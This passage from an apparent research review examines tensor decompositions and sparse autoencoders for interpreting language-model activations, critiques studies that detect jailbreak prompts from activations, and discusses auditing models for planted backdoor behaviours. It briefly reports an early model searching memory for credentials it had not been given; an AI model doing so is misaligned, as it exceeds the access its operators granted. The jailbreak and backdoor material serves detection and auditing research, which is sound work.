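|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention | Random forest | 84.5 | 80.4 | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.5 | 90.1 |
| GPT-J, attention | Linear SVM | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J, layer output | Random forest | 67.5 | 70.0 | 69.6 | 70.0 | 79.2 | 90.4 |
| GPT-J, layer output | Linear SVM | 52.9 | 53.7 | 76.2 | 75.8 | 75.4 | 93.3 |
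| Mamba-2, mixer | Random forest | 78.5 | 79.0 | 93.0 | 93.5 | 80.2 | 81.5 |
| Mamba-2, mixer | Linear SVM | 76.5 | 77.5 | 92.5 | 92.7 | 77.5 | 79.5 |
| Mamba-2, block | Random forest | 75.5 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 86.7 | 82.7 |
| Mamba-2, block | Linear SVM | 76.5 | 77.0 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 88.2 | 79.2 |

Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that attention and mixer outputs separate the two kinds of prompt better than layer and block outputs. This holds in the middle layers but not in every layer. In GPT-J's layer 27, the linear SVM scored 93.3 on the layer output and 77.1 on the attention output. In Mamba-2's layer 62, both classifiers did better on the block output than on the mixer output.

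### The score of 77.1

The linear SVM scored exactly 77.1 at all six attention layers. A classifier that predicts the same label for every prompt would also score the same at every layer, so it is the first baseline to compare with the SVM.

The right comparison depends on what the scores measure, and they look like accuracy, the share of correct answers. With 400 prompts, accuracy in percent has to be a multiple of 0.25, and all 48 Mamba-2 scores in the paper end in .0, .2, .5 or .7, as such multiples do when cut to one decimal. Micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy when there are two classes, so labelling the scores F1 need not be a mistake. For GPT-J, 77.1% is 185 out of 240. If 185 of the 240 prompts belonged to one class, an SVM that had learned nothing from the attention layers could score 77.1% by always choosing that class. The paper doesn't give the class sizes.

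The scores on GPT-J's layer outputs make this explanation less likely. The same type of classifier, on the same prompts, scored 52.9 and 53.7 in the early layers. If one class made up 77% of the prompts, always choosing that class would have scored far higher. Badly scaled features can make a classifier do this poorly, but it would be odd.

Another possibility is that the classes are about equal in size and the attention layers all reflect some simple property of the prompts, with length a good candidate. Jailbreak prompts often contain long role-play scripts, and prompts of different lengths have to be padded or cut to fit into one array. If they are padded, a component can easily reflect how much of the array a prompt fills. All 16 scores for the early Mamba-2 layers lie between 75.5 and 79.0, whatever the classifier, which also suggests a simple signal or a majority class. Training a classifier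 on prompt length alone would be an easy way to test the length explanation.

The best scores are well above 77.1, so a majority class can't explain them. The highest of the 48 scores for GPT-J is 94.5, from the random forest at layer 26. With 240 prompts, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so small differences between the best layers mean little. Length could still contribute, because a random forest can use it in more complicated ways than a linear classifier.

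### Eight models with 20 components

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, extended the analysis to every layer of eight models: three base models (GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), three versions trained to follow instructions, a Llama model with its safety training disabled, and a Mamba model. They fixed R at 20 throughout to balance detail against efficiency and to keep the models comparable.

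They report high F1 scores for all eight models and conclude that jailbreak prompts become separable from benign ones in early layers. In their previous paper, they had found little sign of this in GPT-J's layer outputs, where no classifier scored above 76.2 until layer 26. They caution that a layer where the two kinds of prompt are easy to separate does not necessarily cause the jailbreak. In the Llama model without safety training, skipping the layers that looked most affected stopped 78 of 100 jailbreak prompts and left the answers to 94 of 100 benign prompts intact, although a jailbreak prompt counted as stopped if its answer was truncated or incoherent.

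Using R = 20 for every model and layer is convenient for a detector, but it is not evidence that each layer has 20 meaningful components. Neither paper reports a split-half check or any other test of the number of components.

### What the two studies leave untested

Both studies analyze layers separately, so the layer is never a mode. For a Llama model with 32 layers and two kinds of activations, the 2026 method needs 64 decompositions, with 1,280 components in total. Component 7 of layer 10 need not correspond to component 7 of layer 11, so an analyst who wanted to follow a feature through the model would have to match components by their hidden profiles.

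Because the tensors have no layer mode, the uniqueness of each decomposition depends on the position mode. Without it, prompts and hidden dimensions would form a matrix, whose factorization is generally not unique. But the prompts are free text, so the same position doesn't mean the same thing in different prompts. The components may therefore be mathematically unique and still describe where words fell in the prompts or how long the prompts were.

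Neither paper compares CP with a matrix method. A simple baseline would average each prompt's activations over positions, use PCA to reduce the result to 20 numbers and train the same classifiers. This baseline could do well. In a similar comparison by Sharma and colleagues for LOTUS, PCA came within a point of Tucker when both used all the training data.

Neither paper tests whether different random starts lead to the same components. High F1 scores don't show that they do. If one run finds the prompt profiles A and another finds an invertible mixture AS, a linear classifier can draw the same boundary with either (apart from the effect of any penalty on large weights). Detection can therefore succeed even when no single component is reproducible. The papers also explain little about what individual components mean, because they use the prompt profiles as features and don't interpret the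 position and hidden profiles.

In the 2025 study, Kadali and Papalexakis fitted the decomposition to all prompts before splitting them for cross-validation, so the test prompts influenced the components, though their labels did not. This may have raised the scores only slightly, but the procedure omits a step that a working detector needs. For a new prompt, the detector has to keep the position and hidden profiles fixed and find the prompt's R weights by regression, as in one step of alternating least squares. The components may fit new prompts less well than those used to find them.

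Kadali and Papalexakis don't describe how they divided the prompts for the F1 scores in their 2026 study. The layer-skipping defence is the only part they tested on prompts held out of the decomposition. The jailbreaks in that test came from the same collection as the training examples and didn't include attacks optimized against a model by an algorithm. It is still unclear how well the components would separate an unfamiliar type of jailbreak.

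### Other multi-way work on language models

An August 2026 survey by Tarasov and colleagues covers tensor methods at every stage from tokenization to interpretability. They consider interpretability the most promising stage, but also the least developed after tokenization. Besides Taylor's graphical notation, they discuss three substantive lines of work, which do not include the jailbreak studies. None of the three fits CP to stored activations.

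The three differ in where the multi-way structure comes from:

- Bilinear layers build it into the model. Many language models use feed-forward layers in which one set of values multiplies another after passing through a nonlinear function. Without that function, a three-way array of weights describes the layer exactly, and researchers can study the array without running any prompts. The drawback is that someone has to train such a model from scratch.
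- PolySAE adds it to the sparse autoencoder. A standard decoder sums dictionary directions, so it can't tell a compound concept from two concepts that merely occur together. PolySAE adds terms for products of two or three active latents. A low-rank factorization keeps the cost to about 3% more parameters on the small version of GPT-2.
- TensorLens rewrites the computation of an existing transformer as a four-way array that shows how each coordinate at each position affects every other. The array is different for each input. For 128 tokens and 4,096 hidden dimensions, it would have about 275 billion entries if written out in full.

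Tarasov and colleagues also warn that the factors of a decomposition don't automatically correspond to topics, grammatical roles or other meaningful variables. They note that CP does have a clear interpretation in the special case where the array is a table of probabilities and the profiles are non-negative and suitably scaled. Each component then represents one hidden category, within which the observed variables are independent. This interpretation doesn't apply to raw activations, which contain negative numbers and are not probabilities.

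The survey describes one analysis of data from inside language models that treats layers as a mode. Krishnan and Schulz studied key–value caches, the attention vectors stored for each token to avoid recomputing them, for 1,024 tokens from Mistral 7B and Llama 2 13B. The token and feature modes contained redundancy, but the layer mode had nearly full rank, as did the mode for attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention step). A few layer profiles therefore could not summarize the caches. At equal storage, Tucker was more accurate than CP and the other tensor formats they compared. For the keys, however, unfolding the tensor into a matrix and factorizing that matrix gave a smaller error than any of the tensor formats. JoLT, a later compression method, accordingly reduces only the token and feature modes and leaves heads and layers at full size.

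Full rank along the layer mode for keys and values is a reason to doubt that layers share a few simple profiles, but it doesn't settle whether they do in the residual stream. Each layer computes its keys and values with its own weight matrices, so coordinate 7 of a key in layer 3 has no particular relation to coordinate 7 of a key in layer 4, and one would expect full rank. Residual-stream coordinates do correspond across layers, so this reason does not apply there. The survey lists no study that fits CP to residual-stream activations with layers as a mode.

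## How reproducible sparse autoencoder features are

Most researchers who factorize activations use sparse autoencoders (SAEs), so CP has to be judged against them. Reproducibility is easy to test by training two SAEs on the same activations with different random seeds, which set the starting values, and checking whether they learn the same latents.

### Same data, different latents

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test on several language models. Latents have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to match them between autoencoders. Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an activation vector turns it on, and a decoder vector, the direction it adds to the reconstruction. They computed the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder vectors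 and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the output of a feed-forward layer in the small research model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The threshold for matching latents, a cosine of 0.7, is lenient, since at that cosine only about half of one direction's squared length lies along the other.

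Larger dictionaries overlapped less, as did SAEs that allowed more active latents per token. Longer training increased the overlap.

Latents without a close match in the other SAE are often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Given only this description, a language model could tell with 86.5% accuracy which texts activated the latent, but the latent's cosine similarity with its assigned partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the second SAE would have missed this latent.

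### ReLU and TopK training

ReLU SAEs use a penalty to limit the number of active latents, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest values for each token. Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs share more latents with each other than TopK SAEs do, even at the same level of sparsity. This helps explain why earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 reported that over 90% of latents were shared.

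Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion with many more seeds in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. Their main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each, trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. A latent recurs in another run if any latent in that run has a decoder vector whose cosine similarity with its own is at least 0.7. The paper calls a latent stable if it recurs in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if it recurs in at most 5%. The table compares several types of SAE, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate activation threshold for each latent.

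| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable, but it reconstructs the activations worst, less accurately than even a TopK SAE that uses half as many latents per token. Stability also varies by model and layer. In SAEs with 16,384 latents, 21.9% of the latents were unstable at layer 4 of GPT-2, but only 0.5% at layer 18 of Google's Gemma 2 2B.

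Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking. On Pythia 160M, the average cosine between paired decoder vectors was 0.80 for TopK SAEs and lower for ReLU SAEs. One likely reason is that many latents in the ReLU SAEs almost never fired, which lowered the average. Song and colleagues tuned each type of SAE for the highest consistency, so their figures are closer to a best case. Still, 0.80 is far above the score of about 0.14 expected from two unrelated dictionaries of that size in 768 dimensions.

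Some high reproducibility figures reflect shared initialization. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.93 between two training runs with different seeds. It compares latents with the same index, and for more than 99.5% of them, the best match in the other run had that same index. Independent random initializations would not place matching latents at the same index, so the runs probably started from the same dictionary. *Aligned Training* (2026) similarly argues that archetypal SAEs, which tie latents to examples in the training data, appear stable because of shared initialization.

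### How much unstable latents contribute

In the main GPT-2 experiment, unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. Given the shares in the table, this means about 38 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are stable, about 3 are unstable, and the rest lie in between.

Gerasimov and colleagues then removed stable latents from the reconstruction in one test and four times as many unstable latents in another, which more than made up for the unstable latents' lower firing rate. Removing the stable latents still reduced the explained variance much more. It also worsened GPT-2's next-token predictions much more when the researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model.

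Automatically generated descriptions of the two groups also differ. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responds to words that begin with "Tro", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "no longer" and similar expressions.

However, a latent can have a good description without being stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Few of these SAEs' latents were stable, yet many still received descriptions that predicted well where they fired.

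### Reproducible subspaces

An unstable latent may fail to reappear in a second SAE because that SAE missed that part of the activations, or because it described the same part with other directions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by measuring how well the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable latents covered the unstable latents of another. Those directions did almost as well as the second SAE's own main directions. The unstable latents therefore occupy much the same subspace in each run, but their directions within it differ from run to run.

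They reproduced this effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 had unrelated directions and 20 lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while the other 20 recurred only about 25% of the time. The plane itself was still fairly consistent across runs. CP has the same problem with features that share a layer profile.

In GPT-2 the shared subspace is much larger than a plane. The unstable latents have an effective rank (a count of dimensions weighted by how much each is used) of about 450 to 500 out of 768, compared with about 620 for equally many stable latents. Even a random 500-dimensional subspace would cover 65% of any direction on average. Gerasimov and colleagues caution that mixing within a subspace may not explain every unstable latent.

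Some methods treat the subspace as the unit of analysis from the start. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the activations of a layer into up to 32,000 regions and fit a centre and a 10-dimensional subspace to each. They interpret each subspace as a whole because its axes can be rotated freely, so the data can't support claims about individual axes.

### Uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries

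Sparsity can make a matrix factorization unique. For example, suppose activation vectors are three-dimensional and each combines exactly two of three dictionary directions. The data then lie in three planes, one for each pair of directions. Any two of these planes meet in a line, and the three lines are the dictionary directions. If we replaced the directions with mixtures of them, some of the data would usually need all three mixtures, which violates the sparsity requirement.

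Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. The dictionary has m entries and each data vector uses at most k of them. The dictionary and the weights are then unique, apart from order and scaling, under these conditions:

- The reconstruction is exact.
- No two different sets of weights with at most k non-zero entries produce the same vector. This is called the spark condition, and it holds when every set of 2k dictionary entries is linearly independent. In the terms of Kruskal's theorem, the k-rank of the dictionary must be at least 2k.
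- The data contain enough examples of every combination of k entries. If the weights are random, k + 1 examples per combination are enough.
- The competing dictionary also has m entries and uses at most k per vector.

The proof uses the same idea as the three planes. With enough examples, some k vectors that share a combination in one dictionary must also share a combination in the other. These vectors span the same subspace in both dictionaries, so the subspaces of the two dictionaries match. A combinatorial argument then shows that the individual directions must also match.

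*On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (Garfinkle and Hillar, 2016) extended the theorem to noisy data. If the reconstruction error of every vector is small enough, the error in the recovered dictionary is at most proportional to it. The result also holds if the analyst overestimates the size of the dictionary, although fewer entries are then guaranteed to be correct. Each surplus entry reduces the number guaranteed by one in the best case, and by 63 in another arrangement the paper describes, if 64 entries are active at a time.

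### Where trained SAEs depart from the theorems

Collecting the required amount of data is infeasible. A dictionary of 16,384 latents with 64 active has about 10¹⁸⁰ possible combinations, while Gerasimov and colleagues trained each SAE on a billion tokens. Garfinkle and Hillar require only m combinations to appear, but they need so many examples of each that the total is still far too large. These amounts are sufficient but may not be necessary, so much less data may be enough in practice.

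The TopK SAE with 64 active latents also leaves 10.8% of the variance unexplained, while the theorem for noisy data requires the error to be small on every vector.

A random dictionary of any size meets the spark condition if the hidden dimension is at least 2k, but a trained dictionary may not. In the artificial data with 20 features in one plane, any three of them are linearly dependent, so the condition fails if two features can be active together. Garfinkle and Hillar show that some dictionaries that don't meet the condition can still be recovered, but checking the condition is NP-hard.

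Nobody knows the true number of features, and Song and colleagues showed that training with the wrong number of latents makes the results less reproducible. With 160 latents for 80 artificial features, the best-matching latents had an average cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true directions. Agreement between two runs was only 0.77, because several latents could fit the same feature and the ones kept differed between runs. With 80 latents for 800 features, agreement fell to 0.60.

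Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement between seeds to local optima. The encoder is another obstacle because it is usually one matrix multiplication followed by a cutoff, which may not find the best set of active latents even for a perfect dictionary.

Song and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that TopK training works directly towards the conditions of Hillar and Sommer's theorem because it fixes k and minimizes the reconstruction error. In a test with 16 true features in 8 dimensions, the average cosine similarity with the true directions was 0.97 for the TopK SAE and 0.63 for the ReLU SAE. Random directions would score about 0.6. But their argument also requires the encoder to recover every possible combination of k latents from the vector that combination produces, and training only uses combinations that occur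 in the data.

### Identifiable sparse autoencoders

In May 2026, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello proposed an SAE designed to meet such conditions more closely (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*). They point out that even a perfectly reproducible dictionary doesn't determine which latents are active. Suppose a dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, ½) and (½, 1), and two latents may be active at once. Then the vector (3, 3) equals 3(1, 0) + 3(0, 1), but also 2(1, ½) + 2(½, 1). Two SAEs with this dictionary could therefore detect different features in the same vector.

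Their SAE changes the TopK design in three ways:

1. Latents can have negative values. Standard SAEs often waste two latents on opposite directions.
2. A penalty pushes latents that tend to be active together towards right angles, which would rule out the example above. It only considers combinations suggested by the data, because checking all of them is infeasible.
3. The encoder refines its choice of active latents over five steps.

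Nelson and colleagues prove that if the data are varied enough, two SAEs with low reconstruction error and well-separated latents must have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same active latents. The differences between the two SAEs shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does. When they checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean, they found that their original assumption about the variety of the data was too weak and replaced it with a stronger one.

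On artificial data with unrelated directions, the full version was almost perfectly reproducible. The average cosine between its dictionaries was 0.999, compared with 0.606 for TopK. The table shows the results for Pythia 160M, with 4,096 latents and 40 active per token. The overlap is the number of latents active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Average cosine of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
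|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative values | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

An overlap of 0.398 means that the two TopK SAEs agree on about 23 of the 40 active latents for a typical token. Allowing negative values raises this to about 31 but slightly increases the error. The penalty, which is central to the theorem, lowered agreement on Pythia but raised the overlap from 0.524 to 0.585 on an image model. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the least reproducible SAE. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimization. Their theorem applies once the error is small enough, and an error of 0.148 may still be too large.

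Two other approaches help. Gerasimov and colleagues collected latents from several runs, kept the ones that recurred most often, and briefly retrained the result. This reduced the share of unstable latents with almost no loss of explained variance, but it requires training several SAEs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) replaces the autoencoder with a form of sparse coding. On the image model CLIP, its dictionaries had a more consistent cluster structure across seeds than those of a competing type of SAE.

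### Crosscoders

An ordinary SAE sees one layer at a time. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced a version that covers many layers at once. For each token, a crosscoder combines the activations from all layers into one list of active latents. Each latent then adds a separate decoder vector to each layer. If t runs over the tokens of all prompts, the reconstruction is

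x_tlh ≈ Σ_i f_ti w_ilh,

where f_ti is the strength of latent i at token t, and w_ilh holds its direction at each layer. CP with prompts and positions merged is the special case w_ilh = c_li d_hi. One crosscoder latent can therefore describe the "French" feature that moves from direction u to direction v, for which CP needs two components.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model. Most latents were strongest in one layer and faded, often gradually, in the layers around it. Their directions were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but many drifted substantially even where the latent was still strong. This is direct evidence against CP's assumption of a fixed direction, though some latents kept the same direction across the layers where they were active.

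In the Llama array, the directions of one crosscoder latent take 131,072 numbers, while the layer and hidden profiles of a CP component take 4,128. The crosscoder formula is an ordinary matrix factorization, with tokens as rows and every combination of layer and hidden dimension as a column. Differences between layer profiles, which can make CP unique, therefore do not rule out mixtures of latents, and uniqueness has to come from sparsity. Including more layers may still help, because the spark condition is easier to meet with longer vectors. For example, three latents whose directions are linearly dependent at layer 5 may be independent once layers 6 to 20 are included.

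The evidence on the stability of crosscoders is mostly indirect. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder Paper* reports that training across layers was quite sensitive to the initial size of the decoder vectors. Crosscoders can also compare two models, and an analyst would most want to interpret the latents that belong to only one of them. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found that these latents tended to fire often and for unrelated reasons. Testing different seeds can take little compute for small models. All the training and experiments in *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2025), a replication on a model with 33 million parameters, took less than an hour on one consumer graphics card.

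Transcoders, a type of dictionary related to sparse autoencoders, predict the output of a feed-forward layer from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) trained them with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With a million latents, only 22,000 (about 2%) were stable across seeds. In most configurations, more than half of the shared latents corresponded to single neurons of the original layer, which an analyst could have found without training a transcoder.

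### CP and sparse dictionaries compared

CP relies on proportional variation across the modes for uniqueness, while SAEs rely on sparsity. Crosscoder results make CP's assumption doubtful for many features, and the seed studies show that sparsity alone often fails to produce the same latents across seeds. Sparse CP could combine both constraints.

SAE dictionaries are often much larger than the hidden dimension. The one on Llama 3 8B had 131,000 latents for 4,096 dimensions, a factor of 32. In theory, a CP decomposition can have nearly as many components and still be unique. For the array of 128,000 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096 hidden dimensions, Kruskal's condition guarantees uniqueness for up to 4,126 components, and Domanov and De Lathauwer's condition for random profiles raises the limit to 31 × 4,095 = 126,945. But a fit of that size would be of little use, because it would describe each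 token with 126,945 weights when the token's activations across all layers contain only 131,072 numbers. An SAE has a similar number of features but uses only a few dozen for any one token. With so many CP components, thousands of pairs would also have nearly proportional layer profiles, which makes the components very sensitive to noise.

SAEs reproduce rare features poorly. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, the average cosine between paired latents was 0.96 for those that fired most often and 0.51 for those that fired fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens. Without noise, CP can identify a feature with a distinctive layer profile from a few tokens, but those tokens have to be in the sample. A feature that occurs twice per million tokens has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in 128,000 tokens, whereas the 500 million tokens used to train these SAEs would contain about 1,000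 examples. With a limited number of components, CP will also favour common features because they account for more of the squared error.

Nelson and colleagues needed about four hours to train a TopK SAE on 512 million tokens from Pythia 160M, and about five for their full version. An SAE processes activations in batches and can discard them afterwards. Alternating least squares goes through the same data repeatedly, and storing the activations for 512 million tokens from all layers of Llama 3 8B would take 134 terabytes. Compute also grows with the number of components. With 100 components, updating one set of profiles takes about 13 million multiplications per token, fewer than the 537 million that the encoder of a 131,072-latent SAE needs for a single layer. With 100,000 components, it would take 13 billion, plus the inversion of a matrix with 10 billion entries. CP therefore takes little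 compute for the small fits researchers have tried so far, including the 20-component fits used to detect jailbreaks, and an analyst could easily repeat those from many random starts.

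## The argument from uniqueness to auditability

The survey by Tarasov and colleagues lists no audit that compares CP components with SAE latents, so the case for auditing with CP still rests on an argument. That argument has four premises, and evidence for one is of little use in judging the others.

### What an auditor needs from features

A second party has to be able to check an audit's findings. For features, this comes down to five requirements:

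- A second auditor who repeats the analysis finds the same features.
- A person can read a feature, which means describing it well enough to predict where it will be active.
- The feature applies to new prompts that played no part in the fit.
- Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour as the auditor predicted.
- The features cover the behaviour of interest. Excellent features for grammar don't help to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger switches on.

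A method can meet some of these and fail others. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On Gemma 2 2B, the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the activations with only a modest loss, and its single latents identified chosen concepts about as well as those from the 500-million-token run. But only 2% of its latents closely matched a latent from that longer run, compared with 29% for the SAE trained on 50 million tokens.

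The argument for CP runs as follows:

1. Audit evidence should not depend on a random seed.
2. CP is unique under conditions that an analyst can check.
3. Activations meet those conditions closely enough.
4. The unique components correspond to something the model uses.

If all four premises hold, two auditors should find the same components, and changing a component should have a predictable effect. An analyst can also apply CP to new prompts by using regression to find their component weights. None of the premises requires that a person can interpret the components or that the components cover the behaviour of interest.

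### Evidence that depends on a seed

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability, which they define as agreement between training runs, a "bare minimum" for high-stakes uses of SAEs such as oversight. If two runs produce different features, at most one set can be the true one. A developer could also report selectively, without saying anything false, by training ten SAEs with different random seeds and submitting only the one with no suspicious latents.

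One can object that a finding can be checked even if a second search wouldn't find it again. The first auditor can give a second auditor the latent's direction to test on new prompts and suppress in the model. Paulo and Belrose's latent for Supreme Court citations had no close match in the other SAE, yet its description predicted well where it fired.

This defence works only for positive findings. "We found no feature for deception" is a claim about the whole dictionary, and training with another seed might have produced the missing latent, so seed dependence matters most when auditors clear a model.

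### Conditions that an analyst can check

An auditor can easily check a fit with 100 components for linear independence and for proportional layer profiles. A second auditor can repeat the check from the published profiles, without access to the model.

SAEs have a measurable condition too, so this is less of an advantage for CP than it seems. Nelson and colleagues take the latents that are active in either of two randomly chosen inputs. For any weights z on those latents, the combined vector Dz must satisfy

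(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²,

where D is the dictionary and δ is a small number. This puts a number on the requirement in their uniqueness theorem that latents active together be nearly at right angles, and an analyst can measure δ on a trained SAE.

Uniqueness is only part of what reproducibility requires. Ghosh and colleagues prove that, under four conditions, an SAE trained on a random share of the data approaches the same features as one trained on all of it as the amount of data grows. The two runs must have the same objective, the samples must represent the same population, training must reach the optimum, and the optimum must have only one set of features. The same reasoning applies to CP. A uniqueness theorem supplies the last condition, but the auditors must still agree on R, the scaling and the source of the prompts, and alternating least squares must find the best fit.

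The best reply is that the remaining choices, the rank R and the scaling, are easier to defend than the choice of a random seed. Auditors can set both in a written protocol, then vary them and report which components persist. Repeating small fits takes little compute.

### Whether activations come close enough

The residual stream gives some reason for optimism because all layers share its coordinates. Merging prompts and positions into one mode also removes the need to align words across prompts.

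The main objection is that many crosscoder latents changed direction from layer to layer while still strong. Another, from Tan and Meyer, is that tensor decomposition assumes a linear scale, on which doubling a number always doubles its effect. But layers in models like Llama rescale each activation vector to a standard size before using it, so a component with weight 2 in a vector of length 10 has about the same influence as one with weight 4 in a vector of length 20. Applying the same rescaling before the fit would break the CP structure, but without it the weights don't measure influence.

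How closely activations follow CP form is an open empirical question. An analyst can measure the departure by comparing CP's fit with PCA's and repeating the comparison on separate halves of the prompts, which would take much less work than a full audit.

### A unique answer from the wrong model

In fluorescence, the Beer–Lambert law explains why a component should correspond to a substance. Nobody knows a comparable law for transformers, so the argument relies on Cattell's reasoning that a mixture of influences rarely keeps its pattern when conditions change. A component that keeps the same form across 32 layers and many prompts is unlikely to do so by chance.

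However, a decomposition can be unique even when the model behind it is wrong. Take two prompts, two layers and two hidden dimensions. The feature "French" occurs only in the first prompt, and "formal" only in the second. In layer 1, French has the direction (1, 0) and formal has (0, 1). Layer 2 then rewrites them as (2, 1) and (1, 2). With one column per prompt, the activations are

X₁ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] and X₂ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

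Here X₂X₁⁻¹ equals X₂, which has eigenvalues 3 and 1 and eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The eigenvalues differ, so there is exactly one CP decomposition with two components. One component has the direction (1, 1), is equally strong in both prompts, and triples from layer 1 to layer 2. The other has the direction (1, −1), has opposite signs in the two prompts, and stays constant across the layers. The fit is exact, Kruskal's condition holds, and the core consistency is 100. Yet neither component matches the French or the formal feature, and an auditor would report a feature common to both prompts although none exists.

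More data make this kind of accident less likely. A third layer would fit the same two components exactly only if X₃X₁⁻¹ had the same eigenvectors, so a close fit across 32 layers is far better evidence than a perfect fit across two. But the fit is measured by total squared error, and the compression experiments showed that a model can depend on entries that contribute almost nothing to that total.

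Interventions are a more direct test. In the example, removing (1, 1) would remove part of both features, so an auditor who had labelled it "French" would see the answer to the formal prompt change too.

Intervention results can also be hard to interpret. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes how an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it had not received. An SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Suppressing this feature reduced the behaviour, as expected, and the model pursued the task by ordinary means. But amplifying it also reduced the behaviour, because the model then tended to flag the task as unsafe and refuse. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the act and its wrongness. An auditor who had tested only one direction would have misjudged what the feature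 does. Auditors should therefore write down the predicted effect in advance and test several strengths in both directions.

### A behaviour triggered by one prompt in 1,000

Even if all four premises hold, a CP fit can miss the behaviour the auditor is looking for. Suppose one of the 1,000 prompts in the Llama array triggers a planted behaviour, which adds a new direction, at right angles to everything else, at 64 of the prompt's 128 positions and in 16 of the 32 layers. In those activation vectors, the new direction accounts for 10% of the squared length.

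If the vectors are scaled to an average squared length of 1, the whole array has a sum of squares of 1,000 × 128 × 32 = 4,096,000. The behaviour contributes 64 × 16 × 0.1 = 102.4, or 0.0025%. A weak feature that makes up 1% of the squared length in half of all prompts contributes 0.5%, 200 times as much. A least-squares fit with 100 components will describe many such features before the planted one. Even if the behaviour made up all of the squared length across the entire prompt in every layer, its share would be only about 0.1%.

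Adding components would not fully solve the problem. Even if one of them described the behaviour, it would fail a split-half analysis, because only one half of the data contains the triggering prompt.

The auditor can raise the behaviour's share by choosing different prompts or by subtracting the activations of a reference model that lacks the behaviour:

| Data for the fit | Behaviour's share of the sum of squares |
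|---|---|
| 1,000 ordinary prompts, one with the trigger | 0.0025% |
| 500 prompts with the trigger and 500 without | 1.25% |
| Ordinary prompts minus a reference whose other activations differ by 5% of their length | 1.0% |
| Ordinary prompts minus a reference whose other activations differ by 1% of their length | 20% |

In the last row, the ordinary differences add up to only 4,096,000 × 0.01² ≈ 410, so the behaviour's 102.4 is a fifth of the total.

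Selecting prompts requires some idea of the trigger. The selection can also undermine uniqueness, since a feature that detects the trigger and a feature that produces the behaviour would occur in exactly the same prompts. Their prompt profiles would then be proportional, so a three-way fit could not separate them. Using tokens instead of whole prompts would help if the two features are active on different words. Adding near misses, which resemble the trigger but don't set off the behaviour, would also help.

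With a reference model, an auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but direct subtraction works only if the two models share their hidden coordinates, as a model and its fine-tuned version roughly do. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) used a less closely related reference, a public model trained to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts were very unlikely to include the trigger, so the reference learned the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden behaviour. Prompts on which the two models still disagreed were therefore suspicious.

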